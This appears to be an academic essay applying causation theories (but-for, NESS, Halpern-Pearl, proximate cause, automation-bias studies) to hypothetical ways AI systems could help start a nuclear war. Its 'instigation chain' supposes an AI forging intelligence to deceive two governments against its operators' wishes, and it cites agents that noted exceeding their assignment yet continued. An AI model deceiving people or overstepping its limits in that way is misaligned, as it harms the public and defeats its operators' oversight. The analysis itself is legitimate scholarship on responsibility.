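The main theoretical objection is that Wright's wording leaves "sufficient" undefined. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates this with Wright's example of Pamela, who swallows poison but is shot dead before it takes effect. The poison looks sufficient for death, which would make it a cause. Wright seems to answer that it was not sufficient, since poison can only kill someone who is still alive. The paper accepts that this fact matters but questions how the test, as stated, accounts for it. The general's plan raises the same problem. If the model's only rule were "war if there is a report or a plan", both the report and the plan would pass the test.

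Beckers has a good reply, based on Wright's later clarification: a set is sufficient when it satisfies the "if" part of a causal law, and a structural equation can express such a law. (Beckers reports that Wright is sceptical of structural equations.) But the test then depends partly on whoever writes the equations, who has to know that the early launch prevents the later one.

Lawyers worry, more practically, that NESS counts very small contributions as causes. For example, a president might escalate a crisis if at least six of ten advisers recommend it, where one adviser is an AI program and all ten recommend it. The AI's advice is a NESS cause, because it and any five others make a set that is sufficient but would not be without it. It would still be a cause with a hundred advisers and a threshold of ten. Weigand fears that the Third Restatement's similar idea of a "causal set" will let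 courts blame people whose conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. However, the but-for test would clear all ten advisers, which seems worse. It is probably better to count them all as causes and assess each one's degree of responsibility separately.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for question but allowed the tester to ask it under altered circumstances. On their definition, first published in 2001, X is an actual cause of an outcome, relative to a model, if it meets three conditions:

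- **AC1.** X and the outcome both really happened.
- **AC2.** There is a permitted way of fixing other variables so that changing X would prevent the outcome.
- **AC3.** X contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" could be a cause of a forest fire.

Almost all the difficulty is in the word "permitted". Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions.

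The original version, from 2001, lets the tester give other variables values they did not have. As a safeguard, the outcome must still occur with X in place and those changes made, even if any of the remaining variables are held at their actual values. The updated version, from 2005, adds that the outcome must also occur if the tester makes only some of the changes. The modified version, from 2015, is much simpler because the tester may only hold other variables at their actual values.

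For the AI-run sensor, AC1 holds because A = 1 and L = 1. Under the original version, we set S to 0, as if the older satellite had stayed silent. The sum is then 1 with no launch if A = 0, and 2 with a launch if A = 1, so the launch depends on the AI's report. The safeguard holds because setting A back to 1 restores the launch. The updated version's extra check also succeeds, since setting S back to 1 only adds to the sum. AC3 holds trivially for a single event. Both versions therefore count the AI's report as a cause.

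The modified version does not allow S = 0, because the older satellite did report an attack. With R and S at 1, the launch goes ahead whatever the AI-run sensor does, so A = 1 fails AC2. The pair "A = 1 and R = 1" passes AC2, because setting both to 0 leaves a sum of 1 and no launch. It also passes AC3, because neither change would be enough alone. Each of the three possible pairs is a cause, and Halpern calls the AI's report "part of a cause". Halpern adds that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense, so for most purposes the difference is one of labelling.

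The modified version works best in the general's case. If we freeze D at 0, its actual value, and remove the false report, there is neither an early launch nor a delayed one, and so no war. The report is therefore a cause. The plan is not, because the missiles flew at three and removing the plan makes no difference whatever we freeze. The frozen situation is strange, since the general has every reason to launch at four and does not, but it is a way to isolate what the report did and need not be likely. The original and updated versions reach the same verdicts but take more steps.

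The original and updated versions give different results for a case by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, in which one man loads a gun that nobody fires and someone else shoots the victim dead. An AI equivalent would be a model that draws up a target list for the navy. The navy never uses the list, and the air force attacks using its own. The model's list plainly did not cause the attack, but the original version counts it as a cause. That version lets the tester suppose that the navy attacked and the air force did not, in which case the attack depends on the list. The updated version also requires that, with the list in place, the attack still happen when only some of those changes are made. If the tester changes only the air force's action, neither service attacks, so the list does not count as a cause.

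Halpern also repeats an objection by Jonathan Livengood that applies to both older versions. Suppose one candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate gets no votes. Under the older versions, the two people who voted against the winner count as causes of the victory. This is because the tester may imagine eight of the winner's supporters switching to the third candidate, which makes the count 9, 2 and 8. If one of the two losing voters also switched to the third candidate, the election would be tied. In the same way, an AI adviser that recommended a blockade could count as a cause of the cabinet's decision to bomb. The modified version avoids this.

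It is also easier to compute, which could matter to anyone checking thousands of logged events by machine. But deciding whether a single event is a cause is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Halpern concedes that none of these definitions can be convincingly proved right, only shown to be useful. Their disagreements don't matter if the AI passes the but-for test, because every but-for cause also passes NESS and all three Halpern-Pearl versions. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) also found that a version of NESS matches the Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered. An investigator can therefore start with the but-for test and use the others only if the AI fails it.

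### What "without the AI" means

All of these tests involve replacing what the AI did with an alternative, which the investigator has to choose. The alternative could be no AI system at all, a system that worked properly, or a human doing the same job. The answer often depends on which one the investigator chooses.

| Chain | No AI system | An AI system that works properly | A human in its place |
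|---|---|---|---|
| False-warning | Probably no war | No war | War only if an analyst would have misread the same data |
| Instigation | No war | No war, since it would have obeyed its operators | Hard to say, since nobody wanted a forger |
| Crisis-advice | Unclear, since the crisis had already begun | Unclear, since sound advice might still have favoured force | Possibly the same war, if human advisers were as hawkish |
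| War-over-AI | No war | The same war, since the system never failed | Probably no war, since human staff would pose no such threat |

In the war-over-AI chain, the AI system is therefore a but-for cause under one comparison but not under another. Some philosophers treat the comparison as part of causation itself. On Jonathan Schaffer's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a full causal claim has the form "one thing rather than another caused one outcome rather than another." In the Encyclopedia's example, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because of an allergy. She fell ill because she stole the cake rather than leaving empty-handed, but not because she stole it rather than buying it.

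Lewis would remove a cause "completely and cleanly" from history, which suggests comparing what happened with what would have happened without the AI system. Lawyers usually change less of the history. Weigand quotes the torts scholar David Robertson, who says to correct the defendant's conduct only as far as needed to make it lawful. A court hearing a case against a developer would therefore tend to ask what would have happened if the system had lacked the unlawful defect, rather than if there had been no AI.

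For a defence ministry deciding whether to keep using AI, the most useful comparison is with the people or older software that would replace it. The same comparison would help decide between the competing explanations of the Minab strike, which disagree about whether analysts without AI would have caught the mistake. A flawless system would have spared the school, but knowing that doesn't show which explanation is right.

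People who disagree about whether "AI caused the war" may be comparing what happened with different alternatives. They can often settle the disagreement by stating the alternative, as in "the false report, rather than a correct one, caused the war."

### Does hastening a war count as causing it?

The outcome also has to be compared with a specific alternative. In the general's case, the false report didn't affect whether there was a war, but it did affect whether the war started at three or at four.

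The but-for test would still count the report as a cause if a war at four counted as a different war, because the war that actually happened would not have happened without the report. Philosophers call events defined this narrowly "fragile". Lewis rejected treating events this way in general because it creates far too many causes. If a big dinner slows down a poison, the victim dies later and more painfully, so the dinner becomes a cause of the death. In Jonathan Bennett's example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire.

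In 2000 Lewis proposed another test. Roughly, one event causes another if changing when or how the first happens would change whether, when or how the second happens. The false report meets this test, because if it had come ten minutes earlier or named a different attacker, the war would have started earlier or against someone else. Small changes to the general's plan would have made no difference to the war. The theory still counts Bennett's rain as a cause of the fire, since the rain affected when the fire broke out.

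The report is best seen as a cause of the war even if it only hastened it, just as a murderer causes a death that would have come eventually. NESS and the Halpern-Pearl definition both give this result. How much the report mattered depends on how much sooner the war came. If the general would have launched an hour later anyway, a perfect warning system would have delayed the war by an hour. If the backup was a war that historians thought likely within ten years, a perfect system would have preserved peace for up to ten years, and possibly much longer, since a war that does not start this year may never start. A finding that "the AI caused the war" should therefore include an estimate of when the war would otherwise have begun.

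In most real cases, nuclear war would have been possible but not certain without the AI, as in the crisis-advice chain. Lewis adapted the theory to chance by saying that an outcome depends on a cause if its chance would have been much lower without that cause. If advice from the advisers' programs raised the chance of nuclear war from 30 to 90 percent, it passes this test.

A factor can raise the chance of an outcome without causing it. Suppose the AI recommends a nuclear strike, but while the cabinet is still arguing about it, a submarine captain who has heard nothing of the advice fires first and starts the war. The advice made war more likely but didn't cause it. A factor can also cause an outcome after lowering its chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of surgery that lowers a patient's high risk of a heart attack and then brings one on. The probability that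 a factor was a cause is therefore not the same as the amount by which it raised the risk.

### Long chains

An AI system may cause the first in a long series of events, each of which causes the next, ending in nuclear war. Inferring from this chain that the AI caused the war is valid only if causation is transitive, meaning that whenever a causes b and b causes c, a also causes c. Lewis built transitivity into his 1973 definition, but Hitchcock (2001) argues in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* that causation is not transitive.

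In an example Hitchcock takes from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but hardly anyone would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Lewis answered that it did. He thought people resist this because they confuse what boulders generally do, which is kill hikers, with what happened in this case.

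Lewis's answer is consistent, but it would give odd results in an inquiry. If a false alarm in spring led a ministry to add a safety check, and the check stopped a war in autumn, the false alarm would count as a cause of peace. The NESS test has the same problem, because Beckers argues that a correct reading of Wright makes it transitive. Beckers proposes a stricter version, Counterfactual NESS. Roughly, an event is a cause only if it leads to the outcome by some route, and its absence would not have led to the outcome by the same route or part of it. This excludes the boulder, since the hiker would have survived directly without it.

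Other cases are harder because the result depends on how the tester chooses the variables. In an example that Hitchcock takes from Michael McDermott, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so the terrorist sets off a bomb with the left. The bite does not cause the explosion. Similarly, an AI fault might knock out a satellite link, so that a launch order travels by cable instead. If the model has one variable for the route, the fault is not a cause of the launch. If it has one variable for "the order went by satellite" and another for "the order went by cable", the fault is a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. The tester can hold the satellite variable at 0, its actual value, and remove the fault. The order then goes by neither route, and nobody launches.

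Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, involving a train and a railway switch, and would discard the frozen situation as abnormal because a working link should carry the order. Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer doubt that "normal" has a single clear meaning, and they attribute many such puzzles to badly chosen models. Two careful investigators could agree on every fact about the launch and still reach different verdicts because they chose different variables, so they should publish their equations along with their conclusion.

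A causal chain can also fail because its links use different comparisons. Suppose an AI translator makes an ultimatum blunter than its author intended, and the ultimatum starts a war. The AI caused the ultimatum to be blunt rather than polite. But if the war started because the government sent an ultimatum rather than keeping quiet, and a polite one would also have started it, then the AI did not cause the war.

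An investigator can usually skip the intermediate links and test whether the final event would have happened without the first. In the war-over-AI chain, there would have been no air raid, retaliation or nuclear strikes without the rival's AI programme, so the programme is a but-for cause of the war however many steps lie between them. The same test would make the invention of the transistor a cause too, and the law has separate rules for deciding when a cause is too remote to matter.

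If a suspected cause fails the but-for test, Hitchcock suggests looking for an "active route" from it to the outcome. An investigator picks one path between the two, holds the intermediate events that are not on it at their actual values, and checks whether the outcome now depends on the suspected cause. This gives the right answer for the hiker and the general. But Halpern points out that looking at one path at a time can miss an obvious cause. If a single AI model feeds all three sensors, each path from the model to the launch runs through one sensor. When the other two are held at "attack", the state launches anyway, so no path is active, even though switching off the model would have prevented the launch.

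## When a human decision comes between the AI and the war

In each of the four chains a person gives the order to launch, so the AI's developer can argue that the war was that person's doing. The but-for test doesn't settle the argument, because an AI's error and a leader's order can both pass it. After establishing that something was a cause in fact, lawyers ask whether it was also a proximate cause, one close enough to the harm to carry liability. A common reason for deciding that it wasn't is an intervening act, a decision or event that comes between the cause and the harm. Lawyers say that some intervening acts "break the chain of causation".

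The phrase is a little misleading, because the earlier event is still a cause in fact. In an example from the encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law*, a man stabs someone who would have survived the wound but drowns when a bridge collapses under the ambulance. The victim would not have been on the bridge without the stabbing, but a court would be unlikely to hold the attacker responsible for the death.

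### Free, deliberate and informed decisions

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of how causal chains break in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. On their view, two kinds of event break a chain: an extraordinary coincidence, like the collapsing bridge, and a "free, deliberate, and informed" act by another person who is not working with the first. Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law* (1992) that they thought courts take such distinctions from ordinary causal judgement. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues that experiments in psychology support their view.

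English criminal law has adopted the rule about free acts. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on how criminal courts attribute harm, describes the case of a drug user who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the man who had supplied the drug did not cause the injection, because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision. The article also quotes the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who wrote that a later actor can replace an earlier one as the person responsible if he is an adult of sound mind, fully knows what he is doing, and is not under pressure or stress that the earlier actor created. So the earlier actor still counts as a cause of the harm if the later one acts by mistake, is deceived, or acts under that kind of pressure.

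In the false-warning chain, the head of state is mistaken about the most important fact, whether missiles are coming. The false report also creates the deadline for deciding, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) lists short decision times and high stress among the key features of a nuclear crisis. The order is therefore neither informed nor free in Williams's sense, so it does not break the chain of causation from the model's error to the war.

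The instigation chain is even clearer. Criminal courts treat a person tricked into doing harm as the deceiver's "innocent agent", almost like a tool. Both governments are in that position because the AI system forged the evidence they acted on.

In the war-over-AI chain, Hart and Honoré would trace the war back to the decision to bomb the data centres and no further. The leaders who make that decision know what they are bombing and why. They fear falling behind, but nobody has threatened or misled them, so their decision breaks the causal link between the rival's AI programme and the war. The rival's retaliation does not break the link between the air raid and the war, because the rival is under attack when it decides to retaliate. AI is a but-for cause in both this chain and the false-warning chain, but on Hart and Honoré's view only the false warning is the kind of cause that carries responsibility.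 This conclusion might change if the rival had wildly exaggerated what its system could do, because the leaders would then have acted on a mistake the rival had created.

The crisis-advice chain is harder. The leaders have days to think, the facts they have may be accurate, and they can refuse each recommendation. On Hart and Honoré's view, accepting a recommendation is a free act that breaks the causal chain, unless the programs got an important fact wrong. Criminal law uses accomplice liability to reach people who act through someone else's free choice, so a human adviser who urged a criminal attack might still be liable. Nobody can convict a program as an accomplice, so the account of what caused the war would leave out the AI.

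### How free and how informed?

Courts have stretched these words a long way. *Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that the drug user, an addict craving his next fix, is an odd example of someone choosing freely. In another case, a man spent months secretly drugging a victim to make him doubt his sanity, then encouraged him to drink a fatal amount of whisky. The Court of Appeal accepted that the victim's choice was uninformed because, although he knew he was drinking whisky, he didn't know his companion wanted him dead. And when a police officer fires at a gunman and kills the hostage being used as a shield, the gunman can still be responsible for the death, even if the officer fired voluntarily and was careless enough to be sued.

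The word "informed" is also hard to apply in a warning centre. Suppose the head of state launches knowing that the model raises a false alarm about once in 500 nights. The leader knows that the report might be wrong, but not that it is wrong. If knowing the general error rate were enough to make a decision informed, almost everyone who used a warning system would count as informed, and a supplier could escape responsibility by printing the error rate in the manual. It seems better to ask what the leader believed about this particular report. A leader who launched after officers had said the report was probably false would have a much weaker claim to have been mistaken.

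The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a different approach, which *Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers. The more "expectable" the second person's reaction is, the less likely it is to break the causal chain, whether or not it was voluntary. Feinberg also considered how strongly the first person's act pushed the second person to react. The article applies this approach to the case of a woman who poured acid over a former lover. After many months of pain, and after doctors had ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal. His decision was highly deliberate and informed, but only an extreme injury could have led him to it. The article concludes that the attack caused his death. The jury apparently disagreed, because it convicted the woman of causing grievous bodily harm but not of murder.

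Feinberg's approach gives the same result as Hart and Honoré's for the false-warning chain, because a report of several hundred incoming missiles puts extreme pressure on the people who receive it. In the crisis-advice chain, his approach makes the answer depend on how much persuasion the cabinet needed. If a hawkish cabinet needed very little, the escalation was mostly its own doing, but if the programs persuaded a cautious cabinet over four days, they explain much more of the escalation, even though the cabinet had longer to deliberate.

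### Foreseeability and scope of risk

According to *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a note in the Texas Law Review, most American courts deciding negligence cases now ask whether the defendant could have foreseen another person's later act, even if that act was a crime. Some still give criminal acts extra weight. Courts used to look more at the other person's state of mind. In an old case the note describes, a railway spilled gasoline into a street and it caught fire. The court held that the railway would escape liability if someone had lit the gasoline on purpose, but not if a man had set it alight carelessly while lighting a cigar.

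One recent case involved software that tempted a person to do something dangerous. A driver using a Snapchat filter that let users post their speed hit another car at 107 miles per hour. Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, recounts that the trial court dismissed the injured man's claim because the driver's own conduct had broken the chain of causation. Georgia's Supreme Court disagreed and left it to the fact-finder to decide whether the design was unreasonable and the harm foreseeable. It is in some ways easier to hold a developer responsible when a cabinet follows an AI program's advice than when a driver ignores a warning not to "Snap and drive", because the program is meant to be followed. A developer would also find it hard to call escalatory advice a surprise after Payne's simulations, in which at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every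 game.

The scope-of-risk test is narrower. The Third Restatement limits liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Handing a child a loaded gun is negligent because the child might shoot someone. If the child drops it on somebody's toe, the injury is foreseeable but is not the danger that made the act negligent. The test also explains why some later acts cannot break the chain of causation. Judge Richard Posner, whom the Texas note quotes, observed that a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot avoid liability by blaming the tiger for the mauling.

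A careless developer of warning software is in much the same position as the zoo. The software is dangerous because people will believe its false alarms, so a launch by people who believed one is exactly what the developer should have guarded against. This test is easier to apply than Hart and Honoré's because it doesn't require evidence of what a head of state who has died was thinking. The investigator needs to know what the developer did wrong and why it was wrong.

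The developer might reply that a launch on a single false report is extremely unlikely. American courts often express negligence as B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. If the harm depends on an unlikely intervening act, P is lower, sometimes so low that the conduct was not negligent. But in a nuclear war L is enormous. If the war would do $10 trillion of damage and an extra check on the model would cost $100 million, the check is worth buying if it lowers the probability of war by more than one in 100,000.

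In the war-over-AI chain, an attack can be foreseeable and still fall outside the scope of the risk that made the developer's conduct wrong. Analysts have publicly predicted attacks on a rival's data centres, so a developer could foresee one. But if the developer carelessly failed to test its model for errors, the risk of a foreign air raid is not what made that failure wrong. The raid would fall within the scope of the risk if the programme broke a treaty that the two states had signed to remove the temptation to strike first.

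The table shows whether the chain from the AI to the war survives the human decision under each test.

| Chain | Free, deliberate and informed act | Foreseeability | Scope of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-warning | Survives, since the leader is mistaken | Survives | Survives, since people believing false alarms is the danger |
| Instigation | Survives, since both governments are deceived | Survives if the developer could have foreseen deception by its system | Survives if the developer was careless about deception |
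| Crisis-advice | Broken, unless the advice misstated the facts | Probably survives | Survives if the developer was careless about escalatory advice |
| War-over-AI | Broken by the decision to bomb | Probably survives | Usually broken |

### Is proximity a fact or a policy?

Many lawyers think these limits have little to do with causation. In a 1928 dissent, the New York judge William Andrews wrote that the law "arbitrarily declines to trace a series of events beyond a certain point", and called this "practical politics". Some limits do look arbitrary. In 1866 a New York court held a railway liable for only the first house its fire burned down. Every other American state has rejected that rule. The Third Restatement uses the heading "scope of liability", with "proximate cause" in brackets, and its drafters hope the next edition can drop the bracketed term.

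If they are right, someone who says the leader's decision broke the causal chain is stating a choice about whom to hold liable, not describing how the war came about, so a historian would have no reason to repeat the claim.

Abrams defends the older view that proximity is a real causal relation. Of two causes, C and D, D is closer to the effect if C's influence on it runs through D. Suppose someone leaves a knife on a desk and another person uses it to stab a third. The stabber is closer to the injury, because the person who left the knife contributed to it only through the stabbing. This is an objective fact about the order of causes, much as New York is closer to Boston than Philadelphia is, and it doesn't depend on how much time passed.

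Abrams then has the injured person trace the causes backwards from the injury. The nearest wrongdoer is held responsible first. If that person can bear all the responsibility, the tracing stops, which is what lawyers mean by a broken chain. If not, for example because the stabber is legally incompetent, the tracing continues to the next cause back. In the false-warning chain, it starts from the nuclear strikes and reaches the head of state, then the officers, then the model's report and finally the developer.

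Abrams is right about the order of events. In all four chains the leader's decision is closer to the war than anything the AI did, and no court or government could decide otherwise. But the order doesn't determine where to stop when tracing the cause back. That depends on who can absorb responsibility, and Abrams accepts that normative considerations enter there. A mistaken head of state and a well-informed one come at the same point in the sequence, so the order can't explain the difference between the false-warning and war-over-AI chains.

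*Causation in the Law* takes a middle position that seems more accurate. It argues that policy and causation are not opposed, because one long-standing legal policy is to make responsibility depend on causal contribution. It also accepts that courts sometimes draw the line by asking what risks a person should bear. People tend to bear more of the risk when they give someone a reason to act than when they give only an opportunity. A false report gives a leader a reason to launch, while an AI design tool gives a terrorist only an opportunity to make a pathogen. The distinction is less helpful when states go to war over AI, because a rival's AI programme is also a reason to bomb it.

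### How often people follow wrong advice from a machine

Automation bias may lead a person who formally makes the decision to defer to the AI in practice. Experiments measuring how often people defer to a machine that is wrong have produced very different results.

The experiment closest in design to the false-warning chain comes from Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*. In it, 113 people went through five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw an assessment that they believed came from an AI model. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly safe, but the assessment gave a 67 percent chance of attack and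 recommended a strike.

Of the people who had seen the AI perform well, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those without an AI and 9.1 percent of those who had seen it make one obvious mistake in an earlier crisis. So the advice had a large effect, but more than two-thirds of the people who had reason to trust it still refused to launch. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and only 113 people were split among the three groups, so a few different choices would have changed the percentages noticeably. No group had a human adviser, so Tao can't show that people deferred because the advice came from a machine.

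*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared military cadets with members of the public. In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did a task that 702 young, university-educated people in nine countries had done in 2022. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

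Over all the rounds, cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. They cared more about whether the adviser had been described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret because the total seems to include people who agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change. With five easy rounds per cadet and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the cadets would have had about 524 trials in all, which is close to the 516 reported.

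The largest military study found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarises the results as one of the study's three authors. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when they had more detailed information. They knew that they were taking part in a study, though, and a commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether this had made them more careful than operators in Gaza, some of whom reportedly approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. (Kahn and colleagues think that those reports were probably wrong, and that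 the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.)

Other work also suggests that people resist machines more when the advice is to kill. In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, random AI feedback made people about 20 percent less accurate, but they were less willing to change a judgement from civilian ally to enemy than from enemy to civilian ally. In simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre, people facing lethal decisions did not necessarily consider the AI's data.

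The AI's track record may explain part of the disagreement. Tao's participants had watched the AI get four crises right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. People would trust a missile-warning model far more than either of these systems if it had been right every night for years. But they would also know that a mistake could kill millions, and the Israeli results suggest that this knowledge makes people more cautious.

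### What automation bias does to the claim of a free decision

None of these results shows that people lose the ability to refuse. In Tao's experiment and the easier West Point rounds, participants had evidence that contradicted the machine, and most did not follow its advice. Those who did were careless or too trusting, but they were free to refuse. A leader who approves a strike without reading the intelligence has still made a decision, whether or not the leader deserves blame for it.

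The false-warning chain hardly depends on automation bias. Even a perfectly calibrated officer might pass the report up if there was no independent data to check it against, so the mistake in the report keeps the chain intact. Automation bias matters more in the crisis-advice chain, where a developer would say that the cabinet decided freely. The experiments give that argument some support, since they show that people often reject a machine's advice.

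The same experiments strengthen the case against the developer under the foreseeability test. A developer that knows about them can't claim to be surprised when officers believe a false alarm. Even if only 8 percent of well-trained users follow wrong advice, the developer should expect it to happen over years of use. The defence ministry could also be blamed. In Tao's study, seeing a single failure brought the launch rate back to about the level of people with no AI, so a ministry that never showed its officers a failure would have skipped a simple precaution.

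Sometimes the important human decision comes much earlier. Kahn and colleagues note that military procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure may show no bias. The investigator should then look at the commanders who wrote it, because they decided in advance, probably with plenty of time to think, how much weight to give a warning.

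### Can an AI system's own choice break the chain?

The same question arises one step earlier, between the developer and the AI system. In the instigation chain, the system deceives two governments against its operators' wishes. If a human employee had done this, the employer would say that the employee's free and deliberate act had broken the causal chain. The developer might say the same about its AI and cite records like those from the Hugging Face attack, in which agents noted that they were going beyond their assignment but carried on.

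Current law gives this argument little support. According to *Causation in the Law*, criminal courts distinguish direct from indirect causing only when the intermediate step is a human action. Someone who kills with a spring-gun or a man-trap has killed directly, however complicated the mechanism and even if it depends partly on chance. By that reasoning, an AI system is part of the means by which the developer's conduct led to the war, and its choices don't break the causal chain. But this rule was made for devices that do roughly what their makers intended, and an AI system may devise a plan that its developer would have forbidden.

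Abrams's method gives the same result for a reason that doesn't depend on whether AI systems really make choices. An AI system has no money and no court can order it to pay, so the tracing of responsibility continues past it to the developer or operator. Granting AI systems legal personality might not change much in practice. Abrams suggests that when the nearer wrongdoer is legally responsible but has no money, the more remote one may have to act as guarantor.

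A better argument for developers is that their systems are unpredictable. A system that learns from its surroundings may do things nobody could have predicted in detail, so some commentators have suggested that its behaviour could be a superseding cause, which relieves the developer of liability. According to the Texas note, this argument will probably fail in most cases. The note cites an accident in which a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine lost consciousness and crashed into a badly protected construction site, throwing a worker into a container of boiling liquid. The court held that the contractor didn't need to foresee the "precise manner" of the accident. Similarly, a developer that knows its system may deceive people need not foresee forged intercepts in two particular capitals to be liable. Admitting that a system is unpredictable may even weaken the developer's defence,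 since unpredictability is a reason to test the system harder or keep it away from intelligence files.

The developer would still escape liability if it had done nothing wrong, or if its wrongdoing was unrelated to the war. Suppose it carelessly exposed its customers' payment details, and the system later started a war in a way unrelated to the leak. War is not among the risks that make exposing payment details negligent. But if the developer had released the system after tests showed repeated deception, the war would be an extreme example of the danger that made the release negligent.

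A human who takes over the system is more likely to break the causal chain. If a foreign intelligence officer steals the model, removes its safeguards and orders it to start a war, that is a free, deliberate and informed act, and Hart and Honoré would trace the war to the thief. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains that courts rarely treat an intended result as too remote, even if it came about in a way nobody expected, so it would not matter that the AI chose its own methods. The developer could still be liable under the scope-of-risk test if its security was careless, since good security is supposed to prevent theft by people with bad intentions.

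## Choosing which cause to name

A war can have dozens of causes, but headline writers usually name one. In the false-warning chain, the model's report, the officers' decision to forward it to their superiors, the launch order and the missiles all pass the but-for test. Philosophers call choosing which of these causes to name causal selection. After the Minab strike, officials listed four factors, but a newsletter put only AI in its headline.

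### Is the choice arbitrary?

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that an effect almost always needs several conditions, that the real cause is all of them together, and that people have "philosophically speaking, no right" to call just one of them the cause. David Lewis called singling out one cause "invidious discrimination" and did not explain how it works. Ned Hall adds that a complete list of the causes of a forest fire includes the oxygen and the dry wood as well as the lightning. Hitchcock and Knobe quote all three in *Cause and Norm* (2009) and disagree with them.

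Mill is right that the war needed all of its conditions. But people often agree on which condition to call the cause, which suggests that the choice isn't arbitrary. Almost everyone says that lightning, rather than oxygen, caused the fire. The usual explanations are that people name whatever was abnormal, whatever somebody could usefully have changed, or whatever differs from a comparison case they have in mind.

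Hitchcock and Knobe combine the first two. They argue that people name abnormal factors as causes, and that this habit is useful because abnormal factors are usually the best ones to change. A factor is abnormal if it is rare, breaks a rule or isn't working as designed. In one of their examples, a student fails a test after drinking the night before. She would have avoided the F if she had stayed sober or if a lion had eaten the teacher, but there is no point in planning around the second possibility.

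In the crisis-advice chain, each explanation can lead people to name the AI, the crisis or the weapons as the cause, depending on who is choosing and what they take for granted.

| People name | The AI advice, if | The exchange of fire, if | The nuclear weapons, if |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was abnormal | Cabinets had always relied on human advisers | AI advice had been routine for years | They think that having such weapons is wrong in itself |
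| What somebody could have changed | They run a defence ministry that could have switched the programs off | They are diplomats who could have settled the dispute over the strait | They negotiate arms control |
| What differs from a comparison case | An earlier clash, without AI advice, ended in talks | The month before was peaceful, with the same programs and weapons | Two states with similar programs but no nuclear weapons fought and stopped after a few thousand deaths |

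The facts of the war are the same in every cell, so two people can agree on everything that happened and still name different causes, each for a sensible reason. A difference in moral views can be enough to make them disagree. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which opponents and supporters of abortion rights reached different causal judgements about acts intended to end a pregnancy.

The first row creates a problem for anyone who counts AI disasters over time. AI advisers stand out now because they are new. If every cabinet uses them in 2045, they may seem unremarkable. People may then blame the same kind of war on the crisis instead, so the count of "AI-caused" wars could fall without AI becoming any safer.

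The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed naming whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost, which would give one answer from the second row. This would often favour naming the AI, because changing an advice program is probably much cheaper than settling a territorial dispute or getting rid of nuclear weapons. But if hawkish human advisers would have recommended the same things, changing the program may not prevent the next war.

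The comparison case is probably the most useful of the three for an investigator, because others can check a claim like "the AI advice is why this clash went nuclear when the last one didn't".

### How rule-breaking affects the choice

Experiments show that the cause people name depends heavily on who or what broke a rule. In one by Knobe and Ben Fraser, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Either person could have prevented this by leaving a pen behind. Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

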